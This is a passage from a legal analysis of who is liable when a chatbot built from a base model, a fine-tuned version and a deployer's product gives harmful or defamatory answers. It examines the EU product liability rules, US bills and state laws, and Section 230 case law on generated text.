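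### Which firms are manufacturers

If the chatbot is defective, the user can claim against C because C developed it and put its own name on it, though either would be enough. She can also claim against the manufacturer of a defective component if that component made the chatbot defective and was built into it under C's control. The control condition is easy to meet for B's model, since C chose it and built it in. B's model is a component of the chatbot, and A's model is arguably a component of B's.

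A component maker has a defence if the problem comes from the finished product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. This protects A and B if C wrote a system prompt telling the chatbot to recommend horseradish, or connected it to a database of bad remedies. It wouldn't protect B if the error came from B's own training data.

B might also be liable as a modifier. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law already has a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. The AI Act defines the term only for high-risk systems, and C's chatbot isn't one. The Commission's one-third computation test doesn't extend to liability law.

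Where there is no such threshold, the directive's own test applies. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Under Recital 39, a change in the risk profile alone would be enough, but the article is the binding text.

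This test suits language models better than a computation threshold does. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens falls far below the Commission's threshold, but it could lead a general assistant to recommend dangerous remedies. The test also doesn't require a change to the weights, so a new system prompt could meet it by changing the product's purpose and making the product riskier.

The condition about foresight gives A an incentive to leave likely changes out of its risk assessment. If the assessment mentions that people will adapt the model for health advice, then A foresaw B's change, and it may not be substantial. If the assessment leaves this out, B more easily becomes a manufacturer and can share liability with A. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, a firm benefits from describing future changes broadly. A court could discourage thin risk assessments by counting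 them against A. B may be a manufacturer anyway if it published its version under its own name.

It is also unclear whether B acted outside A's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes, authorises or consents to a change, or if it can still supply updates. When B fine-tunes through A's API, A runs the training and holds the weights, so the modification is almost certainly within A's control. With open weights, B could argue that A consented to the modification. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but A's licence gives everybody permission to modify the model.

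A can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. Running the same questions on the original and modified models would be good evidence. But A loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control. If an open licence counted as consent to such modifications, A would be liable for defects introduced by thousands of strangers. That seems too harsh, and it conflicts with the aim in Recital 39 of making the modifier responsible, so courts will probably require something more specific than a general licence.

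B has a defence of its own if it can prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. Someone who fits a new motor to an electric bicycle isn't liable for brakes that were already faulty. A part of a neural network is much harder to define. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, and Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts damaged its knowledge of others. If "part" means a set of weights, B could use the defence only if it had left some of the model unchanged and could locate the fault there.

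If "part" can mean a behaviour, B could ask both models about horseradish and show that A's model gave the same answer just as often. This seems the more workable interpretation, although B has to prove its case and may no longer have access to A's model. C can't use the defence at all, because the manufacturer of a finished product is also liable for the components it builds in.

All three firms could argue that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is little help with ordinary hallucinations, which developers have known about for years. A might have a stronger case if somebody had planted false medical text in its training data and no known test could detect it. Countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

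### Open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model to a public site is exempt, and in principle so is a non-profit organisation. A company is not exempt if it charges for the software, or if it takes users' personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security and compatibility.

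A is probably somewhere in between. It gives its weights away, but it may do so to attract customers to its paid services, and under the directive, supply in the course of a commercial activity can be free of charge. A's usage policy may also be a problem, because Recital 14 describes licences that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software, and a licence that forbids certain uses may not qualify. Weights also may not count as "source code", since a person can't read them and see how the model works.

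If A and B are both exempt, C alone is liable for a defect it didn't create, as Recital 15 explicitly provides. This makes sense, since C is the one making money from the software, but a small company that downloads a free model from a hobbyist may not realise that it is the only one an injured user can sue under the directive.

### Evidence and payment

The user has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. C and B have most of the evidence, so once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order them to disclose relevant evidence. They may have to compile new documents and present them in a form she can understand. Courts can limit disclosure to what is proportionate and must protect trade secrets.

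The court must presume that a product was defective if the firm doesn't disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. The preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction. B probably has no duties under the AI Act, so the user is unlikely to get a presumption from a breach of that law.

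Another presumption, written with AI in mind, applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The user then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. According to Recital 48, which mentions machine learning, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof difficult. The firms can rebut all of these presumptions. For example, B could show that its model never gives the horseradish answer, even with C's settings.

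These rules work only if the evidence still exists. The user has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable, but OpenAI by default keeps its API logs for up to 30 days. A firm that fails to disclose evidence faces a presumption against it, but it has to disclose only evidence it has. If C never logged the conversation, the user may have to rely on her own screenshot. An AI system that is legally required to keep logs but has no means of doing so is presumed defective, but the AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems.

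If A, B and C are all liable, a court can hold them jointly and severally liable. The user can then collect her full compensation from C, and C can seek shares from A and B under national law. Neither an exclusion of liability in C's terms nor any agreement among A, B and C affects her claim. Her compensation may fall if she was careless, for instance if she left the horseradish on while her skin was blistering.

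The firms can still decide by contract who ultimately bears the cost, and the directive adds a rule for small software makers. If B had fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover when it supplied the model, C can agree not to reclaim anything from B. C would then pay for B's mistake, except for anything it could recover from A. The rule may persuade small firms to keep building models, but it also removes much of B's financial reason to check its training data.

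### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that the product rules don't cover. The proposal, published in September 2022, would have kept each country's rules on fault but made it easier to connect fault to what an AI system did. It would have covered any damage that national law recognises, so it could have helped the man whose reputation suffered.

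Under the proposal, a claimant would have had to show that a firm breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of harm, that its fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the harm. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output, though the firm could have rebutted this. For systems that aren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence, but only about high-risk systems.

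If the man could have proved that B had carelessly failed to test its model on questions about private individuals, he wouldn't have had to prove that this failure caused the chatbot to call him a fraudster. That would have helped, because it is hard to trace a rare falsehood to one stage. But he would still have needed to find B, obtain evidence about its testing without the disclosure rule, and convince a court that B owed him a duty.

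In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The idea has since come back. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in late October that lawmakers were split over new rules. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The product directive already covers injuries from exploding chargers, so the stronger case for a new law is harm like the man's, which the directive leaves out.

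### American rules for those who modify AI

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European directive, and state courts decide most product cases. The majority rule is that electronic data isn't a product for strict liability, according to the host of a blog on drug and device law, who introduced a guest post by Lanphear (2025). However, in *Garcia*, a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot go forward. Several American measures deal with developers, modifiers or users more directly.

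| Measure | Effect on developers, modifiers or users | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | No one who developed, modified or used AI can blame its autonomy | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | Businesses can't blame generative AI for breaking consumer law | In force since May 2024; set to expire in July 2027 |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | A deployer who substantially modifies AI is liable as a developer | Introduced in September 2025; not passed |
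| California's SB 1047 | Large-scale fine-tuners would have had a developer's duties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| White House framework | States couldn't penalise developers for others' unlawful conduct | Recommendation to Congress, March 2026 |

California's AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025). It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). The January 2025 version covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025). Legislators later added "modified", so the final law clearly includes a fine-tuner like B.

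Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* explains that the law doesn't make anyone liable without fault. The man would still have to prove his case, and each firm could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. B couldn't argue that the model invented the conviction by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable fine-tuner would have foreseen that an accurate news archive could lead to false accusations. The two arguments are very similar, and a good lawyer would probably have used the second anyway. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

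Since the firms can still blame each other, the man could end up with less than his full loss. In personal injury cases, a California statute from 1986 limits each defendant's liability for non-economic harm, which includes injury to reputation, to its own share of the fault. If that rule applied to his claim and a jury put 60% of the fault on B, he could collect 60% of his non-economic damages only from B. He would lose that money if B were bankrupt or impossible to find. Under the European directive, by contrast, an injured person can recover the whole amount from any liable firm.

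In Utah, a company that breaks a law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the false statement. If C's chatbot gives false information about a refund, C is responsible as if an employee had given it. The rule is simple and sensible, and nobody has to work out what happened inside the model. But it helps customers in disputes over consumer law, so it wouldn't help the man accused of fraud, who wasn't a customer. It also doesn't make A or B liable unless they broke a consumer law themselves.

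The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would help a plaintiff most. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", which the European directive leaves out. A plaintiff could sue a developer for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or because the product was unreasonably dangerous. Lanphear compares the bill to the European approach.

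He would usually have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. Choosing training data and fine-tuning both count as design, so he could argue that B should have trained the model to decline questions about private people's criminal records. The senators present the bill as a product law that doesn't implicate "expressive speech", but a defendant would surely reply that a false sentence about a person is speech.

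The bill defines a developer as someone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A modification is substantial only if a deployer makes it deliberately, the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it changes the system's purpose, function, design or use. Because A publishes open weights for others to fine-tune, it anticipates fine-tuning, and B's ordinary adaptation might not count as substantial. B would probably still be a developer because it produced its own version. CopyCop's operators would be easier to classify as developers if they fine-tuned Llama for propaganda, since Meta had forbidden such uses.

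A base model developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But it will often be hard to prove that the developer's model contributed nothing, because experiments show that the same fine-tuning damages some base models and not others.

C would be treated better than in Europe. If it used the model as intended, the court would have to dismiss it from the case once a solvent developer could be sued. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, C would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money. This protects honest deployers and still lets the man recover damages if B has disappeared. The clause on shared fault is confusing because it makes each firm "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm that its own conduct caused, although joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss.

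The bill has stayed in committee. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists it as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

California's SB 1047 would instead have used computation and cost thresholds, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of these models would have taken on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That computation threshold is 30% of the one for training, close to the European Commission's later one-third rule. B's ten million tokens would have fallen short of the fine-tuning threshold by a factor of about seven million. The original developer would have kept certain duties for such smaller adaptations of its model.

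California's SB 1047 covered catastrophes such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so it would not have helped anyone falsely accused of a crime. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to any rule that judges a modification only by the amount of computation used.

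### The White House framework and third-party conduct

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress override burdensome state AI laws, and it opposes state regulation of AI development. It also recommends barring states from penalising developers "for a third party’s unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, including laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers.

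The clause about third parties would clearly help Meta if a state tried to fine it over CopyCop's forgeries, but its effect on the A-B-C case is much less clear. A would argue that C, a third party, published the accusation, while the man would reply that he was suing A for its own decision to release a model that invents convictions. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) reads the recommendation as covering developers' liability for others' unlawful use, which could include damages as well as fines. Defamation law also applies to everybody, so the promise to preserve such general laws might save the man's claim.

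The framework doesn't define a developer either. If B counts as one, it could use the same protection when C does something unlawful with its version. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the idea to the legal protection for gun manufacturers. The comparison suits deliberate misuse, where a criminal chooses to do harm with a working product, but not hallucinations, where the user may have asked an innocent question and the product itself supplied the falsehood.

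Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* distinguishes the framework from Section 230, the federal immunity for platforms that host other people's content, because the framework would limit state penalties for third parties' unlawful conduct. The framework doesn't bind courts unless Congress enacts it, and Republicans disagree about it. Two days before it appeared, Senator Blackburn, who had complained about Gemma, released a draft bill that differs from it on developer liability, according to National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

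In June, two House members, one from each party, proposed another draft, which would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. If Congress overrides state AI laws, AB 316 could be vulnerable because it applies only to AI, although its supporters could argue that it merely stops AI companies from using an excuse that nobody else has.

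## Platform immunity and generated text

In the United States, the man in the A-B-C case faces a further obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally stops people from suing internet companies over things that other people wrote. If it covered chatbot answers, his claim could fail before a court asked whether A, B or C had been careless. No appeals court appears to have decided whether it does. The firm whose software wrote the falsehood probably can't rely on Section 230, but a site that only passed it on has a much stronger defense.

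### The statute and its tests

The central sentence of Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) bars courts from treating any provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that lets multiple users reach a server, so this includes websites, search engines and online chatbots. An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

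Under Section 230, if someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who posted it but not Facebook. If Facebook helped to create the accusation, it is also a content provider and loses the protection. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so two firms can both be creators of the same sentence. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, including defamation law, but doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

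Almost any website contributes something to what its users publish, if only the layout, so courts had to decide how much a site can contribute before it loses immunity. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that a number of courts adopted a "material contribution" test, under which a company loses immunity if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In the case that made the test famous, the flat-sharing site Roommates.com had designed its search and email systems to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. The court refused immunity for those systems but granted it for an open text box where users described the flatmate they wanted, even though some wrote discriminatory things in it.

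The text box was a "neutral tool", meaning one that works the same way whether people use it lawfully or not. Courts have since applied the idea to algorithms that recommend posts. A 2016 appeals case, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, is closer to the A-B-C case. A man searched his own name on Google, and one result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. The court held that Google was immune because it had only made small automated edits to other people's text, such as removing spaces. By contrast, a website that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them lost its immunity, even though the records came from others.

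### Who created the sentence

Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, as saying that "Section 230 will not be a defense" for a company whose chatbot creates unlawful content. He and his co-author, Senator Ron Wyden, argued in a 2023 Fortune commentary that the law does not protect anyone who creates content, even in part, and that generative AI creates content by definition.

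The sentence about the man's conviction fits this argument well. No journalist wrote it, and it appears nowhere in B's archive. If "another information content provider" supplied it, that provider should be identifiable.

The law scholar Jess Miers made the best-known case for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that the user is the content provider because ChatGPT does nothing until prompted. She compared its answers to Google's search snippets, since both derive from text that other people put on the web. Courts have also protected autocomplete, even when a search engine suggests words to go with a person's name. Finally, she compared chatbots to the open text box on Roommates.com because they don't encourage users to ask for anything illegal.

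She also worried that without immunity, users could coax a chatbot into an unlawful answer and then sue over it, and that small developers couldn't afford the lawsuits.

The comparison with snippets is weak because Google copied existing words, whereas a language model can assert something that nobody has ever written. The argument about prompts also fails when a user innocently asks who the man is, because the user has supplied only his name. Miers has since changed her mind. By 2026 she was telling Reason that chatbots express their developers' own editorial choices, which makes the developers "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230's protection. She still thinks that Congress will eventually need to create a new immunity for generative AI, and that liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately bypasses reasonable safeguards.

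A different theory treats the chatbot as the other content provider. This fits the statute badly, because a content provider has to be a person or entity. Eugene Volokh, a law professor whom Reason cites, objected that such immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

Immunity makes more sense when the falsehood comes from the user. Suppose a user types that his neighbour is a convicted fraudster and asks C's chatbot to correct the spelling. Returning the accusation with only the spelling changed is close to what Google did in *O'Kroley*. If the chatbot also says that the neighbour stole from a charity in 2019, C would need a different argument for that claim, because the user did not supply it. Courts would have to compare each claim in the output with the prompt.

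### How technical design changes the answer

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, place generative models on a spectrum between a search engine, which Section 230 usually protects, and a "creative engine", which it usually doesn't. A plain pre-trained model is near the creative end. It seldom copies more than short passages from its training text, so they think it is unlikely to receive immunity in many cases.

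At the other extreme, C's chatbot might answer every question only with passages copied word for word from news sites. If one site had falsely reported the conviction, C would resemble Google in *O'Kroley* and would probably be immune. But Henderson and colleagues describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with text from a medical page's list of things not to do. Every word came from the page, but the selection reversed its meaning. A court could reasonably decide that the system, and not the medical site, had created the dangerous advice.

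Document retrieval falls in between, because the model paraphrases other people's documents and may add claims that appear in none of them. Henderson and colleagues warn that linking to a respectable source could even make matters worse by making an invented claim seem credible. A court would have to work out how much of the text came from the documents and how much the model added.

Output also looks more like the company's own speech when the developer hires people to write example answers for training, and more like third-party content when it relies on ratings from ordinary users. The law may therefore favour the less reliable method, because user ratings give the developer less control over quality and users can manipulate them.

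A developer that leaves its model alone may keep its immunity under Section 230, while one that trains the model to stop making false accusations may lose it. Henderson and colleagues call this a conundrum, because Congress passed Section 230 partly to encourage websites to remove bad material. A developer whose model relies heavily on particular texts has a stronger claim to immunity but a weaker copyright defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.

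Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material. Courts could read it to mean that a firm shouldn't face greater liability because it tried to remove false speech. That reading seems sensible for a filter that blocks accusations, but it is harder to apply to fine-tuning, which changes what the model writes as well as what it leaves out.

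### Forrest, Bouck and Meta's advertising tools

The closest rulings concern software that Meta offers to advertisers. Scammers used the name and face of Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, in Facebook ads for fraudulent investments such as cryptocurrency. *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Forrest complained to Facebook for years and sued in 2021. A California state court dismissed his complaint in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. He amended it, and Meta moved the case to federal court.

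In June 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss all of Andrew Forrest's claims against Meta. According to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Forrest alleged that Meta's tools, some of them driven by AI, had helped create and target the ads, while Meta replied that it had contributed nothing material. The judge accepted that optimising an ad's appearance to attract attention could be enough of a contribution to defeat immunity. Because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, the ruling didn't establish what Meta's tools had done.

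*Bouck v. Meta* went further. The plaintiffs had lost money in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters drive up the price of a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, describes three tools the plaintiffs blamed. One picked an ad's layout and placement, the second mixed and matched images and text that the advertiser supplied, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and make new images.

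Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything unlawful. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument, relying partly on an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad aimed at people interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced versions that repeated this, but it also added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income. Seeborg wrote that the added language "was all Meta". He let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud go ahead.

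On the same day, he decided a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, the other way. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted scam ads, and he held that promoting content written entirely by somebody else was protected. Under the two rulings, protection ends where the software adds words of its own. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 covers a model's output only where it repeats text from its sources or its user.

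Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about the March ruling, doubt its reasoning. They think a generative tool should count as neutral because it depends on what the user types and works the same way whether the user's purpose is honest or not. That is a fair point about the tool, but a neutral process can still produce a false sentence that the user didn't write, and the test under the statute is who created the information. They also argue that Seeborg could have reached the same result by finding only a material contribution. By treating Meta as the possible creator, he made direct claims easier, including some for false advertising that don't require proof of knowledge or intent.

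In June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because a federal securities statute bars class actions of this kind under state law. The argument that Meta had helped to write the ads had defeated immunity, but it also made the lawsuit about Meta's own false statements to people buying shares, which the statute covers. In July a court dismissed two similar cases against Meta for the same reason.

A defamation plaintiff could face a version of this problem, because if C's chatbot speaks for C, C can argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the claim. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected this trade-off between immunity and First Amendment protection. In August 2026, a federal judge made it less certain by ruling that social media feeds built from users' own preferences were not the platforms' speech. The firm warns that a feature that adds to users' content might get neither protection.

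### Why the appeals courts haven't settled it

In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still described immunity for generative AI features as an issue of first impression, one that courts have yet to settle. The nearest appellate ruling is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied immunity for an algorithm that recommended a dangerous video to a child. The case concerned recommending a video that someone else had made. Appeals courts disagree even on that simpler question, because others have protected recommendations.

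On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so most of the large AI companies, held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that companies must wait for the trial court to finish the case. This will probably delay appellate rulings on Section 230 further. EPIC, a privacy organisation, supported the plaintiffs. Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms...* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the ruling makes early dismissal harder for small services as well as large ones.

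A company that loses on immunity now has a reason to settle. One that wins on other grounds has nothing to appeal, which was Meta's position after June. According to the Congressional Research Service, no defendant in the early defamation suits over chatbots, including the radio host Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI, had raised Section 230 by the end of 2023. The companies' lawyers may have doubted the defence, or they may only have had better ones.

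### From base model developer to reposted answer

A, the base model developer, would first have to show that it provides an interactive computer service. This is easy if it offers its model through an API. Henderson and colleagues are less sure about models that run offline on a user's device, since the user doesn't connect to a server. They note, however, that a trivial online feature would probably solve this. A firm that only publishes weights has the same difficulty. *Forrest* and *Bouck* don't settle A's position, because Meta both supplied the tools and ran the platform where the ads appeared.

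A would then argue that B's training or C's settings created the accusation. Running the same questions on the original and modified models could also help a court here. If A's model never makes the accusation, A contributed little to what made the answer unlawful, but that would also show that A didn't cause the harm, so A would hardly need immunity. If A's model readily invents convictions, the results count against A on both immunity and causation. The man might also sue A for careless design rather than for publishing. Courts have allowed some design claims despite Section 230, including one about a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving.

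In the A-B-C case, B can point out that journalists wrote its archive, but no article accused this man, so no journalist provided the accusation. B's argument would be good if an article had contained the false accusation and the model had repeated it closely. B's choice of archive might also count as development, although B, unlike the site that paid for telephone records, was not seeking anything unlawful.

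C didn't train the model, so it can argue that the accusation came from B, "another" provider. Henderson and colleagues give this argument some support in a footnote about HuggingFace Chat, which ran only third-party models. They think such a host probably has immunity, while the model's creator may not.

If that is right, an ordinary deployer could claim the same protection, at least if its system prompt had nothing to do with the accusation. The objection is that B gave C only a model, and the sentence didn't exist until C's software generated it. The reasoning in *Bouck* favours this objection, and accepting it would also avoid leaving the man with a claim only against B, whom he can't identify. But Meta had built its own tools, so a deployer that only runs someone else's model could try to distinguish *Bouck*.

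A site that stores B's model files has a stronger claim to immunity than one that runs them, because it generates no text and the man would be trying to hold it responsible for files B provided. A site could still lose its protection by helping to make a harmful model. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, covers a 2025 ruling about EZ Lynk, which ran a kind of app store for car software, including some that defeated emissions controls. The Second Circuit denied immunity at an early stage because EZ Lynk had allegedly recruited the makers of that software and worked with them before launch.

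Goldman worries that the reasoning in EZ Lynk could reach far beyond that case, because every app store sets technical standards and tests what it sells. A model site shouldn't lose immunity just for publishing upload rules or a standard file format, but it might if it helps someone fine-tune a model to write fake news.

A social network where a user reposts the chatbot's accusation has the strongest claim to immunity, because it only hosted the post. *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026), from Mealey's, reports that in April the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to claims that anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook had incited violence in Myanmar. A 2024 trial court ruling in favour of X suggests that using AI to moderate posts doesn't change this. The network's position would be different if its own chatbot wrote the post, as Grok does on X.

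A user who reposts the answer may also be immune, because the statute protects users as well as providers. But it doesn't cover what the user adds, such as the comment "I always knew he was a crook" on a repost of C's answer. In October 2025 a federal judge in Missouri let a claim continue against a state senator who had reposted a false identification of the gunman at a Kansas City parade and added his own caption about violent illegal immigrants.

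### The European hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, also protects companies that store other people's information, but on conditions. Article 6 exempts a hosting service from liability for information stored at a user's request as long as the service doesn't know that the information is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the information or block access to it if it wants to keep the exemption. In a damages claim, the service also loses the exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. The Act forbids governments from requiring a host to monitor everything it stores.

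Under the Act, the man can send a social network that carries a repost a notice identifying the post and explaining why it is false, perhaps with a certificate showing that he has no criminal record. If the network ignores a clear notice, it can lose the exemption, and national law then determines whether it must pay. In America, the network can ignore the notice. Goldman's roundup includes a 2025 California case in which Section 230 protected a website that refused to remove accusations even though the user who had posted them agreed to their removal.

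The exemption fits C's chatbot badly, because C generates the answer instead of storing it at someone's request. The false conviction isn't in the user's question. Courts have begun to treat search engines' AI summaries in a similar way. Techdirt reports that a Munich court refused to treat Google's AI Overviews like ordinary search results. C could claim the exemption if a user typed the accusation into a document that C merely stored.

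Article 6 seems to cover a site that hosts B's model files, since B asked the site to store them. It is less clear what the site would have to do after a complaint. The man's notice would identify one false answer, but nobody can find or delete that answer in the weights, so the site would have to take down the whole model or leave it up. It would also have to run the model to check the complaint, and the accusation might appear only once in a thousand attempts. A host can more easily recognise illegality when a model's description openly offers it for making fake news about real people.

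Notice works better against the firm that runs the model. Henderson and colleagues recommend something like it for persistent errors. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so there may be nothing to take down, but C could block answers that connect the man's name with fraud. Henderson and colleagues warn that people might abuse such a system to suppress accurate reports, as some have abused the procedure for removing copyrighted material.

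### Bills to exclude AI or repeal the immunity

The most direct American proposal was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in June 2023. It would have withheld immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim involved "the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

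The bill's main fault was the word "use", which, as the Congressional Research Service points out, would have extended it to any service using generative AI, not only the firms that offer it. A social network that used a language model to translate a user's defamatory post, for instance, could have lost its protection for the user's falsehood. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* preferred Miers's earlier argument that Section 230 does cover generative AI. Reason makes a more modest objection. It accepts that AI companies may not deserve immunity in most cases, but wants courts to consider the user's role, the safeguards and the type of product, and fears that a blanket exclusion would drive out small companies.

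That last fear is only partly justified, because the exclusion wouldn't have made anyone liable. The man would still have had to prove defamation, and the First Amendment would still have applied. But small firms often settle weak claims because defending them is expensive, and early dismissal is the main benefit Section 230 gives them.

Other proposals would rewrite the statute for everybody. One from Democratic Senator Mark Warner's office would remove the protection where a company had accepted payment to make speech available, or had created or funded the speech, and would make the company prove that it qualifies for protection. This would change little for C, since the present law already excludes creators. It could matter more to a model-hosting site that charges B for storage, because the fee might make the site lose its immunity. The 2023 DISCOURSE Act would in effect have removed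 immunity from certain services that modify other people's information, which could include an AI tool that edits a user's text.

The most drastic option is to repeal Section 230. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would do so two years after the bill's enactment. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and like the AI LEAD Act it will lapse in January unless it passes first.

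Repeal would do little for the man's claims against A, B and C, because immunity probably doesn't protect them anyway. It would mainly expose model-hosting sites and social networks to liability. If courts returned to the approach some took before 1996, a site that moderated its content could face more liability than one that didn't. Henderson and colleagues, who oppose broad immunity for AI companies, would rather protect firms that follow recognised practices for reducing false statements. Unlike immunity or its repeal, that would at least reward B for testing its model.

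## United States court decisions

A company that can't rely on Section 230 is still liable only if the plaintiff proves a claim under ordinary state law. American courts have seldom decided such claims over text from a language model. *Large Libel Models*, a collection of Eugene Volokh's posts at Reason, listed nine libel suits over AI output at its latest count. Only one appears to have ended in a fully reasoned judgment, in OpenAI's favor. The most useful ruling on companies that supply models to other companies came from a case over a boy's death that involved no libel claim.

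### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

Defamation law varies by state, but the elements are similar. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams lists five for Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, which roughly means that it would damage somebody's reputation. The defendant must have published it to at least one third party. It must refer to the plaintiff, the reader must understand its defamatory character, and it must cause injury. Delaware courts, unlike Tennessee courts, presume injury for some accusations, including those of serious crimes, under a doctrine called defamation per se.

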